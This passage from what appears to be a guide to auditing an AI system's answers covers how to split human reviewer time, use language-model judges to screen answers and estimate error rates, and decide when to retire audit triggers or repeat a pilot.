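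The hurried students also reported many of the same defects. If duplicates count as waste, 42% of the reports from five hurried students were useful, compared with 73% of those from one unhurried student. The 10 hours don't include the work of sorting these reports, and they also seem to exclude the time students spent beforehand writing scripts for some of the tests.

The two groups took part in different years, which weakens the comparison. An earlier study of people inspecting requirements documents found no such advantage. One inspector found 18% of the defects in four hours, while two inspectors found 16% in two hours each. Nobody in that study had a deadline, which Mäntylä and Itkonen think explains the difference.

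A second person does reliably find more. Across 13 sets of results that Mäntylä and Itkonen collected, adding a second person raised the number of defects found by 25% to 78%, and by about half on average. But that person doubles the hours, and could have read new answers instead. Suppose that each reviewer independently notices 60% of errors in the example month:

| Next hour of checking | Errors found |
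|---|---|
| Unread answers in the trigger group | 0.54 |
| Second reading of answers in the trigger group | 0.22 |
| Unread answers outside the group | 0.08 |

To find the most errors, the team should read every answer in the trigger group once, then reread the group before reading more answers outside it. The fixed random share is an exception, because its purpose is to learn about the other answers. The team can divide the reading among several people and keep each session to about an hour.

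### Screening with automatic judges

A language model can read all 10,000 answers in the month and flag the ones that look wrong. Suppose that such a judge flags 80% of the wrong answers. Its value then depends largely on how many correct answers it also flags:

| | Judge flags 2% of correct answers | Judge flags 10% of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers flagged | 434 | 1,210 |
| Flagged answers that are wrong | 55% | 20% |
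| Errors found per hour, at 8 minutes a check | 4.1 | 1.5 |
| Human reviews that match the precision of 400 random ones | about 233 | about 348 |

Both judges would help reviewers find errors much faster than the original trigger does. But the judge with more false alarms saves few human reviews when the team is estimating the base rate.

The last row comes from a formula in Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*. Kim starts with the judge's predictions for all the answers, then corrects their average using the differences between human and automatic verdicts in a random sample. If the team would need n* human reviews without a judge, and the judge rates N answers, the number of human reviews it needs is

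n = N(1 − R²) / (N/n* − R²)

where R² is the share of the variation in human verdicts that the judge's ratings can predict. It is about 0.43 for the judge with fewer false alarms and 0.13 for the other. In Kim's own example, a study that would need 200 human reviews needs only 65 if R² is 0.7 and the judge rates 2,000 items. With 400 rated items it needs about 92.

More automatic ratings can't eliminate human review, because n never falls below n*(1 − R²), which is 60 in Kim's example. A small pilot can make R² look too high and leave the team with too few reviews, so Kim suggests planning with a cautious value. Giving more human reviews to the kinds of answer that the judge predicts badly saves at most about 13% in Kim's examples, and only about 2% when the judge's reliability varies less.

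Choi and colleagues found much smaller savings with a different method, which estimates accuracy from the judge's verdicts and uses human reviews to measure how often the judge is wrong. Of 56 pairings of one model judging another on a text benchmark, only six needed fewer human reviews than a random check, and no pairing did on a benchmark with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly but would have required four times as many human reviews as a random check. GPT-5.5 had answered 80.5% of the questions correctly, so a judge that approved every answer would have been right 80.5% of the time. A team should therefore ask how well a judge separates right answers from wrong ones, not how often it agrees with people.

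Kim's method is safer because people's verdicts on a random sample correct the judge's mistakes. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested a related method with simulated judges that were biased, shared most of their errors or were all misled by the same 8% of cases. The estimates remained valid because people checked randomly selected cases, though bad judges can require more human checks.

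As in Yang and Hou's comparison, people also need to read some of the answers that the judge approves. In a blind audit for *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of AI data analysis, people reviewed 225 answers that a judge had passed and 225 that it had failed. The judge had wrongly passed 22 answers and wrongly failed 9. Rechecking only the failed answers would have found less than a third of these mistakes.

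Ordinary review also makes a team less dependent on its judge. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of payments in the US food-assistance programme. When the AI flagged 60% of detectable errors instead of all of them, the number of jurisdictions that reached the target fell from 21 to 17 if people reviewed only flagged cases, and from 27 to 25 if they also did ordinary reviews.

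### When to retire a trigger and repeat the pilot

An audit can keep running smoothly after it has stopped being useful. The results usually show what has happened, provided that the team records errors inside and outside the trigger groups separately:

| What has gone wrong | What the team sees |
|---|---|
| Developers repaired only the audited triggers | The error rate falls in the trigger groups but not elsewhere |
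| A model update moved the failures | Errors increase outside the groups, or unfamiliar kinds appear |
| A trigger has outlived its fault | The group's yield falls to that of random checking |
| Reviewers have stopped noticing errors | Errors fall everywhere, and reviewers miss more of the planted ones |

Repairs to audited triggers can make a system look better than it is. If developers cut the error rate in the example's trigger group from 12% to 3% and change nothing else, the audit shows a 75% improvement, but the base rate improves by only 45%, from 3% to 1.65%. The team should report the weighted base rate to whoever decides on the system's future and look for new triggers among the errors that remain.

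A team can retire a trigger when checking its group finds no more errors per hour than random checking. In the example, where targeted checks take 8 minutes and random ones 6, that happens once the group's error rate falls to 4%. If reviewers check 75 random answers from the group, which takes 10 hours, and find no errors, the rule of three puts the rate below 4% with 95% confidence. If they find one error, they need to check about 120 answers in total to reach the same conclusion. The test assumes that reviewers notice errors, so it is a good time to plant a few and see whether they find them.

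A trigger for very harmful errors may deserve to stay longer. In Lijo's model, checking stops being worthwhile when the error rate falls below

time to find an error / (cost of a missed error − cost of repairing it)

with everything measured in minutes. If finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10 and missing it costs 600, the threshold is about 0.85%. The team would need 352 checks in a row without an error to show that the rate was that low.

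Answers from a retired group should go back into the pool for the fixed random share, so reviewers still see some of them if the fault returns. Before retiring a trigger, the team should consider whether it ever matched the failure mechanism, since reviewers may have focused on the wrong cause.

The random share is too small to reveal a change quickly. If the error rate outside the trigger group doubled from 1.4% to 2.8%, a month's 100 random answers would have about a 47% chance of containing two errors or fewer, which would look normal. The team should therefore repeat the pilot whenever someone changes the model, its instructions or its document index, after a major repair, or when two errors of the same unfamiliar kind appear in the random share. Even if nothing obvious changes, repeating it once a quarter is a reasonable default, because users may start asking different questions.
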